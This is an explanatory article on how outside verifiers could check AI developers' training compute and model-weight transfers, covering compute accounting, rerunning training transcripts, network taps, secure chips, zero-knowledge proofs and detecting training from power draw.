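# Third-party verification of AI training compute and model transfers, and how inspection regimes handle unobserved periods

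## What is to be verified, and the three kinds of gap

Third-party verification of AI training means that someone other than the developer checks how much computing power ("compute") went into an AI model and where copies of the model have gone. The verifier can be an auditor, a regulator, an international inspectorate or a rival government. The operator, which many papers call the prover, runs the machines and makes the claim being checked. It is usually a company and sometimes a state. Most proposals begin with compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives four reasons: the most capable models need it, it occupies large and visible buildings, inspectors can measure it, and few firms supply it. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

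On 18 August 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made the kind of claim a verifier would face. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller training and evaluations continued.

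The statement may be accurate, but an outsider would need much more information to confirm it. They would have to know which models the pause covered, which clusters of chips could have carried the run, and what those clusters were doing instead. Seeing that the machines were busy would not settle the question, because smaller training was still going on. The record would have to cover all fourteen days, including nights, and someone would have to rule out that the company had moved the half-trained model to a rented data centre and continued training there. The public had only the company's word, both for this pause and for the restart after a second pause in September. OpenAI itself announced on 23 October that training had resumed on the 1st, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

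### Training, inference and the compute formula

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively small amount of code that uses them. Training sets the weights. The model processes a batch of data, and a program measures how far the output was from what the developer wanted and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. This cycle repeats for weeks or months on thousands of chips. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions, and it leaves the weights unchanged. The weights and code fit on ordinary storage drives, and anyone who has them can run the model without repeating the training.

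Training and inference both run on AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. The chips in today's large training clusters can do either job, and a visitor can't tell from outside the building which one they are doing. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday describe a recent proposal to remove this ambiguity with "inference-only" chips, which would restrict the operations that training needs. Reinforcement learning makes the two activities even harder to distinguish. In this kind of training, the model produces many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, so a cluster can spend much of a training run on work that resembles serving customers.

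The size of a training run follows from four quantities:

Training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed of one chip (FLOP per second) × utilisation × time (seconds)

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers. If 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, run at 40% utilisation for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), they perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Inspectors can count the chips if they know where to look and which chips took part in the run. The manufacturer's specifications give each chip's peak speed, which is higher for less precise number formats, so the verifier has to know which format the run used. The running time comes from logs, minus any interruptions. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a workload achieves, and it falls short of 100% because chips wait for data and for one another. The operator measures it routinely, but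 an outsider has to estimate it, which makes it harder to verify than the other factors. If an operator reports 30% utilisation and the true figure is 45%, the run used 50% more compute than declared, even if the chip count and hours were correct.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the same quantities to define "large-scale" compute use as what thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months at the industry's usual utilisation. It lists estimating the best achievable utilisation for a given workload as an open research problem. Training compute can also be calculated from the model's design and the amount of training data as a cross-check, but these are among the things an operator least wants to reveal.

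### What a verifier may have to confirm

Five claims come up often. Each has a part that the verifier can confirm by observation and a part that asserts that something is absent.

| Claim | What the verifier can look at | What must not have happened |
|---|---|---|
| A run stayed below a limit | Records of the declared run and its compute | Further training of the same weights elsewhere |
| No undeclared run took place | Nothing in particular | Any run above the agreed size, on any chips |
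| A run is paused | The run's own chips, idle or on other work | Continuation on other chips, or between checks |
| Weights went only to named places | Copies at those places | A copy anywhere else |
| A copy was deleted | The drive that held it | Survival of a duplicate made earlier |

The middle column holds positive claims, which a verifier can largely confirm by checking a sample. An operator who says "we trained this model, on this data, in this way" can save snapshots of the weights during training, and the verifier can rerun a few stretches between snapshots to see whether the results match. The operator does not know in advance which stretches the verifier will pick, so faking any large part of the record is risky.

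The claims in the right-hand column are harder to verify, because one counterexample anywhere makes them false. Suppose a verifier has a one-in-ten chance of inspecting a site on any given day, gives no notice, and always recognises a violation in progress. A forbidden run that lasts 30 days escapes every inspection with probability 0.9^30, or about 4%, while someone who copies the weights in a single day escapes with probability 90%. If the operator can tell which days are safe, both escape every time, and the verifier can't inspect a site it doesn't know exists. Partial coverage can therefore support a claim that no large run took place if every site can be sampled and the inspections stay unpredictable, but a claim that no copy left the building requires nearly complete coverage.

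Size also matters because verification methods often rely on sampling and approximation, as Baker and colleagues point out, so a small violation can be lost in statistical noise. "No undeclared run" therefore nearly always means no undeclared run above some threshold. Compute accounting makes the absence of such a run measurable by checking whether the declared workloads add up to nearly all the work the chips could have done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a hardware design that would support negative claims in this way.

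Nothing comparable exists for weights. A chip running one job is unavailable for another, but copying a file uses almost no resources and leaves the original unchanged. Baker and colleagues chose to account for compute partly because stored data and algorithms take up much less physical space. They suggest that security features on the chips, or devices that intercept traffic between chips, might let a verifier confirm that a model stays contained, for instance if its weights remain encrypted and only approved chips can decrypt them. These protections would have to be in place before the first copy leaves. Deletion is even harder to verify, because watching a drive being wiped does not show whether its contents were copied earlier.

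The list of "named places" may be long even when no one has done anything wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, notes that such a company keeps many models: intermediate snapshots, internal research versions, variants for particular customers, and in some cases weights in a data centre under a customer's control.

Rules on AI may also cover activities outside all five claims. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers a halt that includes research into better algorithms. Counting chips would be a small part of verifying such a halt, and the paper lists 28 candidate methods, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code.

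### Unknown chips, unidentified workloads, unobserved hours

A verifier can miss a violation because it does not know that certain chips exist. They may be in a secret building, in an undeclared part of a known data centre, or spread across many small sites that work together. The chips may also be visible but belong to someone else, because developers can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction, as the UN board's brief warns. In the compute formula, this gap is an error in the number of chips.

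The verifier may instead know about the chips but be unable to tell what they are computing. The formula's error is then in the share of chip time that counts as training. The verifier may need to know whether the work was declared or whether it is training, and a method that answers one question may be useless for the other. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which measures the electric current a chip draws, treats the two questions separately. Its detector for declared work was in alarm 99.8% of the time on undeclared jobs unrelated to AI, while a classifier built to recognise training did not flag the same jobs. Both were correct, because the jobs were undeclared but were not training. The first detector suits a verifier who has to confirm that nothing undeclared ran. It would raise too many irrelevant alarms for a verifier who has to confirm a pause in training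 at a site full of legitimate other work. That verifier needs something closer to the approach of Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, who look for the rhythm of training in a whole facility's power draw.

The operator's own records may not settle the matter either. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, a company that cannot account for all of its compute may be misleading its auditors, or may not know everything its staff are running.

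The remaining gap is time. An inspector who visits for one day in March and one in June does not observe the months between. Cameras also fail, logs break off, and an agreement may limit how often inspectors can visit. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the outside assessments of late 2025 as one-off snapshots of systems that companies frequently update. In the formula, the missing quantity is seconds. For a training run, the loss to verification is proportional to the number of seconds missing, but even a short interval may be enough for a transfer of weights. Baker and colleagues separate declared from undeclared uses of compute, and known from hidden clusters, but do not treat time as a separate category. Their verifier checks periodically "at a chosen frequency". How much can happen between two checks is a separate question, and the answer depends on which of the five claims is being verified.

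Closing one gap does little to close the others. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to show that no undeclared workload ran on a given cluster, and leaves undeclared clusters out of scope. That scope is reasonable for research, but a treaty would have to cover undeclared clusters too. An operator set on cheating will choose the route where detection is least likely, so, as Baker and colleagues argue, a regime's overall chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. They add that an operator could combine violations, such as some hidden chips and some misdescribed work, and stay under every separate threshold while exceeding the overall limit. They suggest setting the separate thresholds lower, for example at half the overall limit.

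The crudest remedy is to shut data centres down, because a data centre without power has no workloads to identify. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a forum survey whose writer disclaims expertise, says that the tools for identifying workloads are not ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. A shutdown would not solve the problem of hidden chips, and verifiers would still need to know that the power had stayed off.

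### Who is checking, and how much they can take on trust

The same evidence can satisfy one verifier and be worthless to another, because verifiers differ in what they are allowed to see and how much deception they must guard against. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four "assurance levels". At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks testing a model, reads a limited set of documents and takes the company's statements largely at face value. At the second, the audit lasts months and includes compute allocation records, samples of training logs and staff interviews. Audits at these two levels cannot be expected to find an undisclosed training run.

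A paid auditor will usually work at one of these two levels, since the company signs the contract and grants the access. This arrangement is about to become common. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that signers of the White House's AI accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Such an auditor can catch carelessness and gaps between policy and practice, but it has to assume that the company is not actively deceiving it.

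An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company for a long period, can see decisions as people make them and ask about things that no document mentions. How much assurance this provides depends on the evaluator's access and authority. If the evaluator has full access to the models, authority to investigate anything, and compute accounting, the arrangement approaches the third assurance level, at which an auditor should be able to detect large undisclosed runs. That assurance still depends on the monitoring equipment working as intended. An evaluator who can work in the office but has no compute records is in a position closer to the paid auditor's.

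A regulator can by law demand records, punish false ones, and work through the operator's suppliers. The UN board's brief, for example, describes a system in which cloud providers would check that a developer had notified the authorities before granting it large amounts of compute. The regulator must allow for a dishonest company. It can normally rely on its own country's courts and police, but its powers don't extend beyond the border.

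An international inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, cannot rely on the host country's courts and police, because the host government may itself be cheating or protecting a company that is. The inspectorate can see only what the treaty allows. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras.

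A rival state has the most reason for suspicion, because the other side may have doctored the chips, the sensors or the software that reports on them. The fourth assurance level is meant for this case and includes unannounced inspections, several independent teams and destructive testing of sample hardware. *Frontier AI Auditing* guessed in January 2026 that this level might be ready by late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

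The operator has as much reason to distrust this verifier. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the talks of early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests, in which Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, and every inspection was also a chance to spy. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt each government would accept. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

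Opinions differ on whether technology can ease that conflict for AI. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude from deliberately pessimistic assumptions that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years. One scheme they describe needs purpose-built monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked. The UN board collected expert estimates of what it would take to build verification into AI hardware, which ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

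## Designs for accounting for training compute

The technology in dispute exists mostly as design studies. Engineers have built some of the parts, but none of the designs described here has yet worked as a complete system against an operator who was trying to cheat. Most of them assume a "covert adversary", an operator who will break the rules only if it can still appear to follow them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) borrowed this idea from cryptography. Such an operator has to escape every check every time, so a verifier can deter it by combining several imperfect checks. The assumption fails for a government that would expel the inspectors, although Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt.

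### Four claims and six layers

Baker and colleagues based their framework on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and published it as a working paper before peer review. They divide the verifier's task into four claims:

- The declared jobs ran as described, so the declared model really came from the declared data and code.
- Those jobs complied with the rule, for instance because the model passed a required safety test.
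- The known clusters ran no other large jobs.
- No large clusters exist beyond the known ones.

If all four claims are true, no large violation can have taken place. Each claim needs its own evidence. Rerunning parts of a declared training run gives evidence about the first, and testing the finished model gives evidence about the second, but neither method can support the last two.

The framework then sets out six "layers", each a family of methods that could, if it worked fully, establish all four claims without the others. One layer uses security features inside the AI chips. With "secure boot", a chip starts only with approved system software, and that software can record what the chip computed and sign the record with a key the operator can't read. This layer gives the most direct view of the computation, but it requires the verifier to trust chips that the operator owns and may have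 had years to study.

Two further layers monitor the chips from outside. Network taps copy a sample of the data passing between servers or chips, and analog sensors record physical quantities such as power draw and temperature. Both can be added to existing hardware, and their makers can design them solely for security. However, the verifier has to infer the computation from the copied data and sensor readings. Sensors can show that a chip was working hard but not which job it was running, so Baker and colleagues pair them with reruns of the declared jobs.

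The remaining three layers depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. The published credits name 287 contributors from OpenAI for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3, and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and these counts probably exclude the people who build and maintain the data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators send all relevant employees on routine visits to an office the verifier controls, so that a visit doesn't identify anyone as a whistleblower. However, an operator might confine a violation to a few loyal and closely watched people, and it will need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

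Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent". This is fair as a comparison of the layers that rely on people with those that rely on machines, because anyone who tampers with a sensor or alters a chip design can disclose it. The two external layers, the taps and the sensors, are less independent of each other, since both need computers that the two sides have jointly secured to analyse the data they collect.

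The people-based layers could start soon. For the other three, Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the open technical problems were receiving little or no work. A verifier facing a rival state cannot rely on the chip designer, the cloud provider or the user, as ordinary computer security usually can.

### The accounting, step by step

Compute accounting checks the claim that known clusters ran no other sizeable workloads. The verifier first counts the chips and establishes how many hours each was active, for example by metering the electricity of the unit that powers each server and using seals and cameras to reveal tampering. Multiplying chips by active hours gives chip-hours.

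The next step is to estimate how much work those chip-hours could have produced. The verifier takes the peak speed of the chip, from the manufacturer or from a physical examination if the manufacturer might be colluding, and multiplies it by the best utilisation an operator could plausibly reach on this kind of job. The verifier then works out how many operations the declared jobs required, either from the design of the model and the amount of data or by profiling a rerun of part of the job. Dividing the declared operations by the hourly output of one chip gives the chip-hours that the declared jobs explain:

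Chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

If subtracting these from the inventory leaves too little compute for a forbidden run, the accounts support the claim that none took place.

For example, a cluster of 100,000 chips running day and night for 100 days uses 240 million chip-hours. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and true utilisation is 40%, the cluster performs about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even if the operator declares all of it, the verifier's conclusion depends on the utilisation it assumes.

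| Utilisation the verifier assumes | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours unexplained | Equivalent in chips for the full 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 240 million | 0 | 0 |
| 42% | 229 million | 11 million | 4,800 |
| 50% | 192 million | 48 million | 20,000 |

An error of two percentage points makes it look as if 4,800 chips spent the whole period on undeclared work. Over 100 days, that many chips could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Shavit lists the training compute of PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022, as 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the chips could have trained it more than six times.

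The opposite error is worse for the verifier. If it assumes 40% and the operator reaches 42%, the declared jobs need only 229 million chip-hours. The accounts still balance, but 4,800 chips are free for other work. Baker and colleagues therefore want the verifier to assume the highest figure achievable in practice, and accept that honest operators will then have trouble explaining their chip-hours. They suggest that the verifier help such operators tune their software, and perhaps compensate them. The software help would amount to technology transfer, which rival governments may not like.

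The number of chips left unexplained depends on the size of the cluster as well as the size of the error. The same two-point error in utilisation leaves about 480 chips unexplained in a cluster of 10,000 and about 48,000 in a cluster of a million. The first figure is well below the "thousands of high-end chips" that Baker and colleagues treat as large-scale. A verifier who wants to rule out a run of fixed size therefore has to estimate utilisation more precisely each time the operator adds chips.

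That precision is hard to get because utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, hardware and software quality. Records of similar jobs and theoretical models of the chip can narrow the range, but Baker and colleagues expect significant error to remain. They describe two other ways to do the calculation, both using physical measurements.

One design is to estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips consumed. The energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the traffic to and from memory, and the temperature and age of the chip. Meta saw throughput vary by 1–2% with the time of day while it trained Llama 3. Chips also often perform more operations than the model strictly requires, because training software discards intermediate results to save memory and computes them again later. A treaty could cap the ratio of total operations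 to required ones. Banning the extra operations would simplify the accounts but make training substantially less efficient. It would have little effect on inference, where the two figures normally match.

The other way is to compare each chip's power use and data traffic over time with the pattern the declared job should produce, and count the hours that match. This could expose an operator whose software is more efficient than the verifier believed, because a different algorithm may well produce a different pattern. Baker and colleagues leave open whether someone could imitate a pattern with less work, and the experiments on power measurement are relevant to that question.

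Even good accounts will leave some compute unexplained, so the parties need to agree beforehand how to respond. Some of it will have gone to climate models or other non-AI work, which the operator could move to other kinds of chip or, where it is not sensitive, show to the inspectors. For what is still unexplained, Baker and colleagues propose escalating responses: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, closer monitoring of the equipment, a temporary shutdown of the cluster, and finally partial penalties. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya adds that the parties should first test the system to learn which innocent faults it produces. The agreement will collapse if they treat every fault as cheating, but if they routinely excuse faults, a cheater can pass off a violation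 as one.

### Checking a declared run by repeating parts of it

The accounts are worthless if the operator can invent jobs to explain chip-hours that went to something else. Re-execution is meant to prevent this. The idea comes from "proof-of-learning", which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a way for developers in an ownership dispute to show that they had trained a model themselves and had not stolen it. The developer keeps the intermediate results of training, which a thief who copied only the finished weights would not have. Shavit adapted the method for a verifier who wants to know what a developer did.

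During training, the operator keeps a record, which Shavit calls a training transcript. It contains the settings and random seeds, the data in the order of use, and regular snapshots of the weights. The operator gives the verifier a hash of each part instead of the record itself. A hash is a short string computed from a file so that nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same string. From then on, the operator can't change the record without the verifier noticing. The operator must make this commitment before the verifier says what it will check.

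The verifier then picks some pairs of neighbouring snapshots at random. The operator loads the earlier snapshot of each pair, with the data and code used after it, into a "trusted cluster". This is a small set of chips that both sides have examined and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes and repeats that stretch of training. If the run had 1,000 stretches and the verifier picks 20, the check uses about 2% of the original compute.

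Finally the cluster compares its own result with the snapshot the operator recorded. If W is the recorded set of weights at the end of the stretch and W′ is the recomputed set, the test is whether

‖W − W′‖ < ε

where the left-hand side is the distance between the two sets of numbers and ε is a tolerance that allows for small random differences. Only the verdict leaves the cluster.

Shavit's 2023 design added a link between this record and the physical chips. At random moments, each chip's built-in software would interrupt its work, copy the part of the model held in its memory, and store a hash of the copy. Inspectors would later examine a random selection of chips, read the stored hashes, and require the operator to produce a training record that led to each one. A single chip may hold millions or billions of weights, so a wrong record has practically no chance of matching by accident.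 For runs of 10^25 FLOP or more, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the nuclear agency employed in 2021, could cover the world's chips.

Later work has relied less on the snapshots than Shavit hoped. They depend on security features inside the chip, and hundreds of thousands of chips without suitable features were already in use when Shavit wrote. The chip's software also cannot easily distinguish training from other heavy computation, so Shavit had to exempt a fraction of chips from monitoring. Baker and colleagues give external devices as much weight as chip features, and Cankaya recommends that the field strongly de-prioritise work on chips that two rival states could both trust. Both designs keep the transcript, the commitment and the random reruns.

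Forgery remains an open problem. In proof-of-learning, the forger is assumed to have only the finished model, but an operator under inspection also has the true training record and might spend more compute on a false one than the original run used. Researchers later found false records that passed the original proof-of-learning test. In 2023, Choi and colleagues responded by also requiring that the initial weights and the order of the data be verifiably random, and that each snapshot show signs of having "memorised" the most recent training data. Baker and colleagues adopt these requirements. The defences have done well in the few experiments so far, but no one has proved that they would stop a new kind of forgery.

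Timing somewhat favours the verifier, because the operator has to commit to its record without knowing which tests the verifier will use. The verifier can keep some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, and if records are stored, tests developed later can expose earlier forgeries. A forger also needs chips to produce a convincing record, so good compute accounting limits how much anyone can forge. Compute accounting and record testing each cover a weakness in the other, so a serious failure in one would damage both.

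Reinforcement learning fits this scheme less well, because the operator can't commit at the outset to data the model hasn't generated yet, or to a random order for that data. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the operator generated the data, but they don't yet have a tested procedure. This gap is considerable because OpenAI's August 2026 pause was in reinforcement learning.

### When an honest rerun gives a different answer

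The main objection to re-execution is that an honest operator may fail the check. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the chip model, how the operator divided the work among chips, the software library versions and the number of requests processed together. These small differences grow over thousands of training steps. By the time an inspector asks for a rerun, the operator may have replaced several libraries, and even the original machines may no longer reproduce the old result.

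Proof-of-learning allows for random variation from hardware by setting a tolerance ε and repeating only short stretches of training, so that differences have little time to grow. Baker and colleagues add that this variation was small compared with the signs of cheating in some of Choi and colleagues' training experiments. If that holds in general, a verifier can measure the normal variation and set the tolerance just above it.

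Cankaya objects to relying on a tolerance for rounding differences, because an operator could hide something within it. He proposes recording everything that affects rounding: the type of chip, the exact weights, the division of work among chips, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. During inference, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and logging it takes a single integer. With this record, a different machine can follow the original order of additions and reproduce the result exactly. Software changes can then be handled by archiving, since the verifier needs to know which version ran on which day and what order of operations it used.

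This is a good but limited answer. Cankaya supports it with his earlier paper, which reproduced inference on Qwen3 4B, an open model with four billion parameters, using an emulator he describes as an unoptimised proof of concept. A training run on tens of thousands of chips is far larger, and the order of operations could vary in many more places. For training, the practical choice today is still to set a tolerance and argue how much could be hidden within it.

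### Rented chips and divided runs

Many developers rent their chips, so part of their inventory appears in another company's records. Under Baker and colleagues' framework, both the owners and the users of large clusters file declarations. An auditor could then compare the cloud provider's provisioning records, which show how many chips each customer had and for how long, with the customer's account of what it ran. The provider would not need to inspect the customer's computations. A financial audit could add a third set of figures, based on payments for the chips.

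Baker and colleagues also see the provider as a source of warnings, because it can reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its own machines before an international inspectorate does. Its failure to report one would therefore suggest complicity. These comparisons are of little use to the verifier when the provider and the customer are the same company, as with some of the largest developers, or when one government controls both.

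A large run may also appear in the records as many small ones. Under a treaty limit of 10^25 FLOP per run, twenty jobs of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would each be within the limit, but if each job continues from the previous job's final weights, together they are a single run of 10^26 FLOP. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights generated in a known way from a short seed. A verifier can regenerate those weights, so a job that started from another job's weights would fail the test.

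Fine-tuning can't follow that rule because it starts from an existing model. The verifier would instead have to match the starting weights to the final weights of an earlier declared job and add up the compute across the chain. The limit would then apply to the total compute used to train a model, however many jobs the operator split the training into. Shavit accepts that operators must keep transcripts for small runs as well as large ones, because a fragment of weights from one chip does not show how large a run it came from.

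Training runs can also be split across several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that developers prefer a few very large data centres when there are no restrictions, but that under a ban a cheating state could spread a run over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Verifiers might therefore have to monitor fairly small sites. If several companies contribute chips to one run, an inspector who audits only one of them sees a small share of it. Shavit would have an international verifier treat all operators as one and draw its samples from the whole world's stock of chips. For practical reasons, he expects this to work only for the largest runs.

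### Inspectors, taps, secure chips and proofs

Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Cameras can't show what a chip is computing, so on its own this approach best suits a cluster that is supposed to be switched off. Inspectors would not need to estimate that cluster's utilisation, the most troublesome number in the accounts, but they would still need to look for unmetered generators and power cables.

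Where chips must keep working, Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between them. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange weight updates, while the text going in and out of a finished model needs very little bandwidth. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and only a slow link to the outside. The group could serve customers but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. The verifier would need access to the cables but not to the code. The slow link would still let through the text that a model produces during reinforcement learning, so the method restricts only part of that process. It also weakens as researchers find ways to train with less communication.

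| Route | Readiness | What the operator has to expose | Whom the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras, power switched off | Available now | Buildings, chip counts, cabling | Its own inspectors |
| Limits on connections between chips | Minor changes to existing technology | Cabling and network layout | Its inspectors, and the assumption that training needs fast links |
| Network taps with reruns | Parts exist; no complete system | Hashes outside the site; full data inside a sealed room | Its own small devices and the guards |
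| Security features in chips | Some on sale; unlikely to withstand a state | Signed records of jobs | The chip's designer and manufacturer |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Working for small samples of inference | Usually the model's architecture | The mathematics and the software that implements it |

Cankaya gives the most detailed design for verification through network taps. The taps sit on the cables that carry requests and answers in and out of a group of AI servers. They have no software to attack and only compute hashes of the passing data. Only the hashes leave the building. The operator keeps the data, and the verifier can later choose any hash and demand the data behind it. The operator feeds that data into a sealed room on its own premises, where at least three separate computer systems repeat the computation and check the result against the rules. The verifier trusts one system, the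 operator another and a third party the last. Nothing leaves the room unless the systems' answers agree.

Researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronic devices that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple ones. Cankaya's design therefore requires each side to trust only its own machines. The parts that both sides must be able to examine, such as glass splitters that send an identical copy of a signal to each party, have no computing ability. The computationally intensive reruns can take place on ordinary AI chips that nobody trusts. A small secure device gives such a chip the inputs but withholds the operator's claimed result, so even a doctored chip can't simply return the expected answer.

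Products similar to much of the hardware are already sold commercially. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp the traffic on its Frankfurt network. But nobody has yet combined the parts or shown that the combined system can withstand attack. The filter that removes hidden signals from network traffic has not yet been built in fixed circuitry, and it is undecided what kind of alarm would be safe from interference when the three systems disagree. Monitoring training would also require either taps around the entire cluster or much faster ones inside it. Cankaya presents the draft as his current best idea and asks specialists to find its mistakes. He also acknowledges that it relies heavily on guards and inspections, so the taps are closer to the low-technology route than they first appear.

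Verification based on security features in chips relies less on guards and more on manufacturers. Companies already sell versions of Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data, and the UK AI Security Institute has used them in a trial of confidential model evaluations. Baker and colleagues doubt that they would withstand attacks by a determined state. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing about as many chips as Nvidia shipped in 2023 would cost $120 billion.

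Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are meant to avoid replacing the chips. A secure processor would accompany each AI chip, record what it does and control which other chips it may communicate with. Both would sit in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues report that funders granted $4.1 million for the work that year. That is a very small sum for equipment that would have to withstand intelligence services.

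Zero-knowledge proofs would make both the sealed room and the trusted chips unnecessary. These cryptographic proofs show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs, but they take a long time to produce. zkLLM, a system designed for language models, needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, one chip would need about 12,000 years to prove every forward pass over a trillion tokens of training data, and more time to prove the part of training that adjusts the weights. Proving a random sample of 1,000 passes would take about nine days, which is why Cankaya thinks sampled proofs of inference may already be useful.

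Proofs of training are further from practical use. Shavit judged in 2023 that cryptographic methods could not scale to the largest runs. Rounding is a problem here too, because these proofs work with whole numbers and AI chips do not. A proof that followed the chip's rounding exactly would require even more computation. Most systems also reveal the model's architecture, although researchers have shown how to hide it for one simpler type of network. Zero-knowledge proofs are Cankaya's second choice, to replace the sealed room if they become efficient enough.

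### Trade secrets and concentrated power

Re-execution requires an operator to put its weights, data and code into a trusted cluster that a rival helped to build. These are the operator's most valuable assets, and a copy would be worth more to the rival than the treaty. The usual safeguard is to restrict what information can leave the cluster. The cluster reports little more than pass or fail, and the operator watches every cable and every person leaving the room. Cankaya also counts failures as leaks, because a dishonest device could deliberately produce a wrong answer to block a report, and the missing report would itself carry one bit of information. He therefore wants the parties to agree on a maximum number of such faults.

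Simple rules suit computers better than human inspectors, who learn by following up on what they find. Baker and colleagues think that human auditors could detect more than fixed tests, though with some loss of secrecy, and refer to a proposal by Harack and colleagues to isolate volunteer auditors physically. AI auditors might detect more than fixed tests while preserving secrecy, since their memory can be wiped afterwards, but it is uncertain when they will be reliable enough. Verification also affects customers' privacy, because checking inference by rerunning it requires storing what they typed. A tap or sensor could also be used for espionage, so Baker and colleagues want simple devices with open designs, and want operators to take random samples of them apart.

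The objection about power is harder to answer with engineering, because some designs would control chips as well as observe them. A chip that slows down unless it receives regular permission to run can enforce a treaty, but whoever issues the permission can also cripple another country's industry. Baker and colleagues propose requiring several parties to approve any such action. Alternatively, a small set of the operator's own chips could issue the permits, and the verifier would monitor them but have no veto. Baker and colleagues also decline to recommend better lie detectors for staff interviews, because governments could easily abuse them.

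Shavit's design and that of Baker and colleagues both exclude personal computers and small clusters from monitoring. Shavit considers monitoring them ethically unacceptable, and cites the history of arms control to argue that the strictest possible verification may make states less likely to comply. The exclusion leaves a gap, because a model from a forbidden run can later operate on ordinary hardware, and Baker and colleagues concede that even small-scale use can be dangerous. As chips get faster and algorithms more efficient, the same capability also takes fewer chips each year, so a verifier who wants to keep controlling it has to monitor ever smaller machines. Baker and colleagues think that no regime could do this indefinitely. They propose monitoring only the most advanced models, to give societies time to prepare defences before the same capabilities become cheap to develop.

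## Experiments on detecting training from power use

In 2026 several research groups tested whether an outside party can recognise AI training from the electricity that chips draw, even when the operator tries to disguise the training. The verifier would own the meter and clamp it to a supply cable, so the readings would never pass through the operator's hardware or software. The study by Kimpson and colleagues is closest to what a treaty would need, because it assumes a meter on the supply of a rack or a whole facility, where inspectors could plausibly install and guard one.

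### The rhythm of synchronous training

A large training run uses thousands of chips working in lockstep. In each iteration, every chip processes its share of a batch and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then exchange their results, and none can start the next iteration until the slowest has finished. They draw much more power while calculating than while exchanging results. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply to smooth out these swings, gives the example of a 50,000-chip job that might draw 35 megawatts during calculation and 7 during the exchange.

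Inference has no such shared cycle. A server that answers many users adds new requests and drops finished ones at every step, so its workload keeps changing, and long prompts cause bursts of power use at irregular times. Inference power may fluctuate even more than training power, but the fluctuations are spread over many frequencies. On a chart of fluctuation strength against frequency, training shows a narrow peak, which engineers call a line, while inference shows a broad hump.

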